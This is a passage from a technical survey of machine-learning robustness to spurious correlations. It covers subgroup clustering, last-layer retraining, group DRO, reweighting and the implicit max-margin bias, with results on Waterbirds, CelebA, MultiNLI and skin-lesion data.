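| Digit eight, after removing 95% of the eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Benign lesion that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

These clusters match the subgroups much better than chance but are often far from pure. By these figures, the cluster for waterbirds on land contains about 51 of the subgroup's 56 training images, plus about 217 waterbirds on water.

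The learned features almost completely separated skin lesion images with coloured patches from those without. After merging clusters, Sohoni and colleagues identified patch-free benign lesions with precision above 0.99 and recall above 0.97. In 70% of runs, these lesions split further into clusters with different biopsy rates. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network had received no labels for patches or biopsies.

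In CelebA, clustering features from a general-purpose image network identified blond men with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68. Features from the network trained on hair colour separated them from blond women much less cleanly, which makes sense because gender only modestly helps predict hair colour. Better clusters raised the second network's worst-group accuracy, which was 53.7% with clusters from the hair-colour network, 87.3% with clusters from the general-purpose network and 89.3% with true group labels, compared with 40.3% for ERM. On the other datasets, clusters from the task's own network worked better.

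Even when a group can be found in the features, training may not be able to improve performance on it. For the biopsied lesions, Sohoni and colleagues measured how often the network scores a malignant lesion higher than a benign one. The rate was 0.875 for ERM, 0.876 when training used clusters, and 0.875 when it used the true group labels. One would expect this if the group is inherently hard.

### What a difference in accuracy implies

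Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a network is more accurate on one of two groups in the same class, its features must partly separate the groups. The prediction is a fixed function of φ(*x*), so if the features had the same distribution in both groups, the network would make each prediction equally often in both and be equally accurate on both.

They illustrate this with two groups of equal size, where accuracy is 90% in the first and 60% in the second. Of the correctly classified examples, 60% come from the first group, and of the misclassified ones, 80% come from the second. Suppose we guess "first group" whenever the classifier is right and "second group" whenever it is wrong. We would identify the group correctly 65% of the time. For accuracies *p* and *q*, this rule is right with probability

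$$\frac{1+|p-q|}{2}$$

Within one class, whether the prediction is correct depends only on the features φ(*x*), so the best rule for guessing the background from the features does at least as well as guessing it from correctness. Kumar's accuracies are 93.6% for waterbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land. If we draw equally from both groups and guess "water" when the prediction is correct and "land" when it is wrong, we are right about 68% of the time, so the features can distinguish the two backgrounds at least that often.

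Rare groups are harder to pick out. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, they account for only about a quarter of the errors at these accuracies, because far more waterbirds are on water, where the error rate is 6.4%. This may partly explain the impure clusters.

The argument applies only to the images on which the accuracies were measured. A network that has fitted every training image has no accuracy gap on the training set, so the argument implies nothing about the training features that GEORGE clusters. The network may still be less confident about some groups, and GEORGE can use this because one of its clustering options uses only each example's distance from the decision boundary.

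Groups can be perfectly separable without any difference in accuracy if the last layer gives no weight to the direction that separates them. In the example with two features, the positive groups around (4, 4) and (−4, 2) are easy to tell apart, but both score 12 under the weights (−1, 4), so a classifier with those weights classifies them equally well. We can check this on a real network by changing its last layer while keeping its features fixed.

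### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the following procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Build a small group-balanced dataset. In the main version, this means keeping all validation images from the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others.
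4. Compute φ(*x*) for these images and rescale every feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
5. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
6. Repeat the fit ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation data, chose the strength on the other half, and then refitted on all of it. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, so each fit uses 532 images. The penalty is needed because that is fewer than the number of features.

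They tested the procedure on the three standard datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In CivilComments, the attributes are mentions of demographic groups such as women or Muslims. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
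|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining needs group labels only for the validation set, but it did about as well as group DRO, which needs them for the whole training set.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data works better when the network has not already trained on those data. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced data from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. When they instead removed the minority groups from ERM training and used them only to fit the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5%, even though the feature extractor was trained on less data. A likely reason is that features look more reliable on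 examples the network has already fitted than on new ones.

Retraining can also shrink the accuracy gap between subgroups without changing how well the features separate them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer on Waterbirds. The accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land fell from 23.7 percentage points to 2.5. The features were unchanged, but the new layer made much less use of the difference between the two groups.

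### Where the core feature comes from

A linear layer can only combine the numbers it receives. If a new last layer classifies 92.9% of the worst group correctly, the features must already have contained enough information about the birds, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A low score would be less conclusive, since extracting the information might take a more complicated function or more data.

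Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original networks, with their last layers intact, on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on their version of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey-background images. For a network trained without any minority images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The last layer was therefore already using the birds, but the background often outweighed them. The class score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like adding log-odds from two cues.

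However, a network trained only on grey backgrounds reached just 75.2% worst-group accuracy on ordinary images. It can't have learned the link between background and class, because its training images had no land or water. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy too, so a low score on composite images doesn't by itself prove that a network learned a shortcut.

The networks in these tests had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and much of their information about birds came from that pretraining. Without it, ERM reached 6.9% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new last layer, even though its other layers had never been trained on Waterbirds. The success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what ERM can learn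 from 4,795 images. CelebA provides better evidence, because it has 162,770 training images and retraining the last layer reached 85.0% without pretraining.

Experiments with small networks trained from scratch also show how the shortcut affects the core feature. In one, networks classified digits into five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. When colour was unrelated to class, ERM scored 94.5% in the worst group. The next table shows the results as the link between colour and class became stronger.

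| Colour matches class | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The features lost some information about digit shape, but much less than you would guess from the ERM accuracies. This is consistent with a shortcut slowing the learning of other features without stopping it.

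Some of the information may not come from learning the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or one on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below. As a control, they trained a network on the top digits alone and then fitted a new last layer to the full images. This network distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy and sevens from nines with 92.5%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly, training on the full images gave better features than the control only for sevens and nines, where accuracy reached 99%. When the shortcut predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, training on the full images gave better features for all three pairs.

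A network's worst-group accuracy before retraining is a poor guide to the quality of its features. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, this accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but retraining the last layer raised it to between 88.0% and 93.1% in every case. The network with 24.1% had the strongest weight decay, but its features contained roughly as much information about birds as those of the other networks. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* later used last-layer retraining to compare training methods, and found that features from ERM were highly competitive with those from group DRO. It also found that choosing a better base model made more difference than choosing a better training method.

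The small balanced set is enough to learn weights for good features, but not to learn the features themselves. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

### Splitting the error into two terms

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that expresses presence and use together. Let Δ_spur be the average difference in mean features between groups of the same class with different attributes, and let Δ_core be the average difference between classes with the same attribute. Both describe the features. Let β be the weights of the last layer and Σ the covariance of the features. After cancelling factors, the formula for the usual case in which a minority group is worst becomes

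$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{2}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}},\qquad c=\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}}$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The shortcut term *s* is zero if the groups have the same mean features or differ only in directions to which the last layer gives no weight.

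An expression like this holds under strong assumptions, namely that the features in every group are normally distributed with the same covariance, that the attribute shifts the mean equally in both classes, and that the decision boundary lies midway between the classes. Any of these assumptions can fail for real features.

Even so, the formula helps to interpret the accuracies that Le and colleagues report for Waterbirds. Under the normal assumption, an accuracy of 96.5% for waterbirds on water puts their average score 1.82 standard deviations from the boundary, and 72.9% for waterbirds on land puts theirs 0.61 away. The sum of these distances gives *c* = 2.42 and the difference gives *s* = 1.21. The same calculation for landbirds gives *c* = 3.72 and *s* = 1.52. The two values of *c* should be equal, so the boundary is probably not midway. It seems to favour landbirds, the more common class.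 Averaging the two classes cancels that effect:

| | Core term *c* | Shortcut term *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 3.07 | 1.36 |
| After retraining the last layer | 3.08 | 0.27 |

On this rough estimate, retraining removed about four fifths of the shortcut term, moved the boundary and left the core term unchanged.

Park and colleagues also plotted Waterbirds features in two dimensions, and the ERM features grouped mainly by background rather than by bird. This is consistent with the success of retraining. Such plots show which images have similar features overall, but a linear layer can use a single direction in which the birds differ, even if the backgrounds differ more.

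Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, examine where minority examples lie in such a space. In their model, the label *y* and the attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, and *a* equals *y* with probability ρ. Each example has the features (*Ba*, *y*, noise), where *B* sets the strength of the shortcut. The centre of class *y* is then ((2ρ − 1)*By*, *y*, 0). The squared distance from an example to its own centre, minus the squared distance to the other centre, is

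$$-4\left[1+(2\rho-1)B^2\,a\,y\right]$$

Majority examples have *ay* = 1, so they are always nearer to their own centre. Minority examples have *ay* = −1 and are nearer to the wrong centre whenever (2ρ − 1)*B*² exceeds 1. With a 95% correlation, as in Waterbirds, this happens once *B* is above about 1.05, so a shortcut only slightly larger in scale than the core feature puts every minority example nearer to the wrong centre.

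Li and colleagues use this displacement to find minority examples without group labels. If the shortcut is weaker than the threshold, the minority examples stay near their own centre and the method can't identify them. In the model, every example also has a perfect core feature, so a last layer that used only that feature would make no errors, wherever the minority examples lay. The position of the minority examples therefore shows that the shortcut is strong in the features, but the last layer determines whether it causes errors.

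### What retraining leaves behind in skin lesion images

Le and colleagues also applied last-layer retraining to skin lesions, with less convincing results. They trained on 14,445 benign images, 46% of them with a coloured patch, and 1,914 malignant images, none with a patch. Since no malignant images with patches existed, they pasted patches onto some malignant images for the validation and test sets. The balanced validation set had 60 images per group.

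| Group | Standard network | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues call the rise from 64.4% to 85.8% an improvement in worst-group accuracy because they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. By the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch, and worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 77.7%.

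Much of that gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold. The training set had over seven times as many benign as malignant images, whereas the retraining set had equal numbers. Retraining on it would make the network more likely to predict "malignant" whether or not it had relied on the patch. Among images without a patch, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points for malignant lesions and fell by 17 for benign ones. The average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

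The standard network was about equally accurate on malignant images with and without a pasted patch, so the patch seems to have had little effect on its predictions. Nauta and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they pasted patches into malignant images. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes. This may be because pasted patches look different from real ones. All the malignant patches in the retraining data were pasted and all the benign ones were real, so the new layer could have learned to tell them apart. The balanced data would then have introduced a new shortcut.

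Le and colleagues base their own criticism on activation maps, which show where in an image a feature responds. Some features responded mainly to the patch, and retraining had switched these off. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch when there was one. The retrained layer kept some of these mixed features, and its overall maps still highlighted patches in some images.

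A mixed feature isn't necessarily harmful if its two parts add up. If one feature equals core plus shortcut and another equals the shortcut alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the core. But the penalty on the weights makes this cancellation less likely, because it tends to remove features by setting their weights to zero. On average, it zeroed 96% of the weights for skin lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. If the feature instead switches from the lesion to the patch, subtraction can't recover the missing information about the lesion.

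The maps are suggestive evidence at best. Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets. A map also shows where a feature responds but doesn't show whether that response changes the diagnosis. Testing this would require adding real patches to malignant images, or removing them from benign ones, and checking whether the retrained network's diagnoses change.

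Kirichenko and colleagues found a clearer limit to last-layer retraining in ImageNet networks. They measured how often the networks follow an object's shape when its texture suggests another class. The standard network did so 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

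## Why do reweighting and worst-group training fail when every group label is correct?

Last-layer retraining uses group labels only after ordinary training has finished. The labels can instead be put into the training loss, so that mistakes on rare groups count more from the start. This works for models that have to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. But a network that can fit every training example doesn't face that trade-off, so correct group labels can make almost no difference.

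### A case where the labels are enough

In a two-feature example from Sohoni and colleagues, using group labels determines whether a linear model classifies the small groups correctly. The large positive group is centred at (4, 4) and the small one at (−4, 2), and the negative class is a mirror image. Let α be the small group's share of its class. For linear models with a regularized logistic loss, Sohoni and colleagues prove that ERM's worst-group accuracy in a family of such distributions is only O(α), meaning at most a constant times α once α is small. Group DRO reaches 1 − O(α). As the small groups become rarer, ERM misclassifies nearly all of their examples, while group DRO classifies nearly all of them correctly.

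The distributions in this family must change along with α. If they stayed fixed, group DRO would not become more accurate as a group became rarer, because its objective does not depend on the groups' shares.

The regularization matters as much as the labels do. Suppose that every example lies exactly at the centre of its group, that the loss is *e*^(−*m*) for margin *m*, and that the weight vector can have length at most *R*. A short calculation shows that ERM misclassifies the small groups once α/(1 − α) falls below 0.4*e*^(−5.37*R*):

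| Limit on length, *R* | ERM fails on the small groups when α is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.0009% |

Without a limit, ERM eventually classifies both groups correctly for any α, and the direction of its weights approaches (−1, 4), the same direction that group DRO gives. So the group labels help here because the limit forces the model to favour some groups over others, and ERM does this according to group size.

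### How reweighting and group DRO use the labels

Let *L_g*(θ) be the average training loss in group *g*, and *p_g* the group's share of the training data. The three methods combine the group losses differently:

$$\text{ERM: }\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)\qquad\quad\text{Reweighting: }\sum_g L_g(\theta)\qquad\quad\text{Group DRO: }\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1/*p_g*, where *p_g* is its group's share of the training data, so every group's average loss counts equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

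A maximum is awkward to minimize directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a weight *q_g* for each group, with all the weights adding up to one, and alternate between two updates:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\nu L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\nu L_h(\theta)}},\qquad\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The first update moves weight towards groups with a high loss, at a speed set by ν. The second is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss, with step size η. For example, if ν is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1.0 above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by 1% per step, or about 150-fold over 500 steps. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches. It takes less than 5% longer than standard training. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst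 group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

Reweighting fixes each group's weight in advance from its size, which may not reflect how hard the group is to learn. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points and one parameter in which group DRO attains a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives 1.0.

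### When the network fits every group

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, using a ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, for MultiNLI. They trained with the usual amount of regularization for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Training, ERM | Training, group DRO | Test, ERM | Test, group DRO |
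|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

Both methods reach almost perfect training accuracy in every group. On test data, group DRO does no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. It beats ERM by 17 percentage points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues summarize all three results as showing no improvement.

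Reweighting and group DRO both act through the training losses, so they have little effect once those losses are near zero. Because losses are never negative, a small overall average also limits each group's average. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1/86 of the training set, so their average loss can be at most 86 times the overall average. If ERM brings the overall average down to 0.0001, their average loss is at most 0.0086. A network that nearly minimizes the ERM objective therefore nearly minimizes the group DRO objective too. The DRO weights also barely change, because each update multiplies a group's weight by *e*^(ν*L*), which is close to one when the group's loss *L* is near zero.

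Group labels tell the training procedure which examples belong to the rare group, but the network already classifies all of those correctly.

### Why the weights cancel

Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, so even when the losses vanish, a weighted loss might lead to a better network than an unweighted loss does. For linear models, there is a fairly simple argument that it doesn't if training continues for long enough.

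When the margin *m* is large, the logistic loss is close to *e*^(−*m*). Multiplying this by a weight *c* gives

$$c\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln c)}$$

The weight has the same effect as subtracting ln *c* from the margin. For a waterbird on land compared with a landbird on land, *c* is 3,498/56 = 62.5 and ln *c* is 4.1. The two weighted losses are therefore equal when the waterbird's margin is 4.1 larger than the landbird's. That difference is large when margins are around 2 but trivial when they are around 1,000.

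To see what happens to the classifier, write a linear model's weight vector as *R* times *u*, where *R* is its length and *u* its direction. Only the direction affects which class the model predicts. Let *m_i*(*u*) be the margin of example *i* when the length is one. The weighted loss is then

$$\sum_i c_i\,e^{-R\,m_i(u)}=\sum_i\exp\left[-R\left(m_i(u)-\frac{\ln c_i}{R}\right)\right]$$

If the model can separate the classes, it can always reduce this loss by increasing *R*. As *R* grows, (ln *c_i*)/*R* goes to zero, and the examples with the smallest margins account for almost the whole sum. The best direction is then the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible, whatever the weights are. Unweighted training, where every *c_i* is one, therefore leads to the same classifier. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*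 uses this equivalence to cover reweighting and ERM with a single theorem.

Gradient descent gets there without anyone controlling *R*. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after *t* steps on separable data, the weights of a linear model have the form

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and ρ(*t*) stays bounded for almost all datasets. As the margins grow, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary. The final direction therefore depends on where those examples lie, and repeating or reweighting them can change only ρ(*t*). *Position* (2026) notes that later work extended the max-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor.

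Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained how the effect of fixed weights fades. Group DRO changes its weights during training, so it needs a more general result. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that a linear classifier still converges to the max-margin solution if each example's weight settles at a value above zero and the step size is small enough.

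In the squared-loss version of Zhai and colleagues' result, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. The example weights change the proportions in that combination, but not the set of parameters that training can reach. If the *n* inputs are linearly independent, this set contains exactly one solution that fits all *n* examples, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero must end there. Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model on six images, five of the digit zero and one of the digit one. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

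They also extended the squared-loss result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The proof doesn't carry over to logistic loss without regularization, because the parameters then grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. *Contextures* (2025) describes the result as showing that reweighting in this general sense cannot improve over ERM. That claim is too broad for practice, where training stops after finite time and often includes regularization.

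The shared solution can also be a good one, as the two-feature example shows. Example weights that cancel are a problem only when the max-margin classifier itself uses the shortcut. This can happen when memorizing a few exceptions takes smaller model weights than relying on the core feature.

### How quickly the effect fades

The theory describes the end of training, which models approach extremely slowly. According to Soudry and colleagues, the loss falls roughly as 1/*t*, but the distance to the max-margin direction usually falls only as 1/ln *t*. By their formula, the smallest margins after a million steps are around ln 1,000,000 = 13.8. An extra margin of 4.1 is 30% of that, and reducing that share to 5% would take about 10^36 steps. So if real networks behaved exactly like these linear models, group weights would retain some effect for as long as anyone could train.

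Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, weighting the two classes at 17 different ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images each network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs without regularization, there was no clear relation between the weights and the number of images labelled as dogs.

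The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weighting but different random starting points. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine random starts, which reduces some of the variation. Still, the weighting seems to have affected predictions no more than the random starting point did. Changing the labels of 5% of the training images, so that the true classes overlapped, did not restore the effect of weighting.

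Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize sentences with the same meaning. But with the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights can still matter at the usual stopping point. In the main experiment with cats and dogs, the two classes were equally common. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, weighting the loss to compensate did not balance the predictions. None of their experiments included a deliberate shortcut, so they are good evidence that weights lose their influence but do not measure accuracy on groups that contradict a shortcut.

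The exception in Waterbirds looks real. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison ten times and measured accuracy after 300 epochs. Worst-group accuracy averaged 68.1% for ERM and 75.2% for group DRO, with standard deviations of about two points. The gain is smaller than the 17 points in Sagawa and colleagues' table, but larger than the variation between runs.

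It is unclear why Waterbirds improved and CelebA did not. The ratio between the largest and smallest groups is similar in both, with a logarithm of 4.1 in Waterbirds and 3.9 in CelebA. Shorter training does not obviously explain the difference either, because the number of steps times the learning rate is about 11 for the Waterbirds networks and 6 for the CelebA ones. Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some effect in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs during training, and lost it when the normalization was removed. But the ResNet-50 has batch normalization on both datasets.

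Group weights might also fail before the margins have grown very large, because a higher margin on a training image helps with new images only if the network achieves it by relying more on the bird. If the network instead memorizes details of that photograph, the weight can have its full effect on the training loss without changing test accuracy.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

Sagawa and colleagues restored the effect of the group labels by preventing the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One method was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss. They raised the multiplier from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one epoch for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The table again shows worst-group accuracy.

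| Dataset and method | Training, ERM | Training, group DRO | Test, ERM | Test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong ℓ2 | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong ℓ2 | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

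Regularizing ERM, which doesn't use group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A network that can't fit every training example must get some wrong, and under ERM these errors fall on the rare groups because they contribute least to the average loss, as in the two-feature example. Group DRO instead keeps training accuracy high in the rare groups, and with regularization the generalization gap is small enough for that accuracy to carry over to new images.

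The cancellation argument also explains why the penalty works. The penalty limits the length *R*, which keeps ln *c*/*R* from going to zero. A network can classify 97.5% of a group's training images correctly and still have modest margins, so the losses stay large enough for the group weights to matter. Zhai and colleagues prove a matching result for very wide networks with squared loss. If a regularized, reweighted network still brings the training loss below ε, its outputs are within roughly √ε of ordinary ERM's. In their six-image experiment, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1, while a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and led them to different solutions.

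Other forms of regularization do not necessarily have this effect. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the influence of the weights. They expected this because dropout does not penalize large parameters. For BERT on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven ℓ2 penalties from 0.01 to 10, but none improved worst-group accuracy, and only early stopping helped.

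A drawback is that the regularization now determines how much the group weights count. Byrd and Lipton ask how one should choose an ℓ2 penalty in order to get the intended weighting, since the two quantities seem unrelated. Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty, the stopping time and other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels there too. With this tuning, they compared ERM, reweighting and group DRO:

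| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The reweighting experiments drew each group equally often, which gives the same average loss as multiplying each example's loss by 1/*p_g*. Reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the image datasets but worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it apparently put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this because it shifts weight away from a group once that group's loss is low. Average accuracy fell by one to four percentage points with either method.

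More recently, Kumar used the same kind of balanced sampling with true group labels on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 85.8%, and accuracy for landbirds on water rose from 77.8% to 89.7%, while the two majority groups each lost two or three points. The balanced and ERM networks had the same architecture, starting weights and number of epochs. Such a large difference would be surprising if both had reached the max-margin limit, so the simplest reading is that the reweighting still had an effect when training stopped, as it did in the tuned networks of Sagawa and colleagues. But Kumar reports only one run and gives neither the number of epochs nor the balanced network's training accuracy.

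Such gains may not extend far beyond these benchmarks. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on more realistic tasks, where such methods mostly failed to improve on ERM even with early stopping.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize less well than large ones. In the regularized group DRO network for Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its training loss:

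$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

Here *n_g* is the number of training examples in the group, and *C* is a constant chosen on the validation set. The square root comes from standard theoretical bounds, in which the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The best value for Waterbirds was *C* = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The two groups therefore have equal adjusted losses in group DRO when the training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

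This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy hardly changed. With *C* = 4 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose further for the small groups but fell for the large ones.

The adjustment would do nothing in ERM, since adding a constant to an average doesn't change which parameters minimize it. It also depends on regularization, because if a network can bring all the training losses to zero, the largest adjusted loss is *C*/√56 and can't go any lower.

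### Losses that change the margins

Another approach lets the network fit every example but changes the solution it converges to. Kini and colleagues give each group *g* three constants in the loss:

$$\ell_g(m)=\omega_g\ln\left(1+e^{\iota_g}e^{-\Delta_g m}\right)\approx\exp\left[-\left(\Delta_g m-\iota_g-\ln\omega_g\right)\right]$$

The approximation holds for large margins. The weight ω*_g* and the additive term ι*_g* shift the margin by a fixed amount, so their effect fades as margins grow. The factor Δ*_g* multiplies the margin, so its effect does not fade. Two groups have equal losses when their values of Δ*_g m* are equal, so halving a group's Δ doubles the margin required for the same loss.

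Kini and colleagues prove that linear models trained with this loss approach a modified max-margin classifier, in which each group has its own minimum margin. For Waterbirds they set Δ*_g* to (*n_g*/*n*_max)^0.3, where *n*_max is the size of the largest group. This gives the following values:

| Group | Δ | Minimum margin, relative to landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1.00 | 1.0 |
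| Waterbird on water | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.29 | 3.5 |

At the beginning of training, when all margins are still zero, a small Δ has the unwanted effect of reducing an example's gradient just as a small weight would, so waterbirds on land start with 29% of their normal influence. The additive term can compensate for this early on, which is why the full loss includes it even though its effect disappears later.

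Their experiments used a ResNet-50 without tuning the exponent of 0.3. Worst-group test accuracy after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs, was as follows:

| Change to the loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive term | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative factor | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

Standard deviations were one to three points, so the additive term made no clear difference, while the multiplicative factor raised accuracy by about five to seven points. Both findings fit the cancellation argument, but the gain from group DRO alone does not if the networks were close to the limit.

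One can also keep ordinary weights and change the shape of the loss instead. The weights cancel because the logistic loss falls exponentially. Zhai and colleagues discuss a loss that falls only as a power of the margin, 1/*m^a*. Multiplying this by *c* gives

$$\frac{c}{m^a}=\frac{1}{\left(m/c^{1/a}\right)^a}$$

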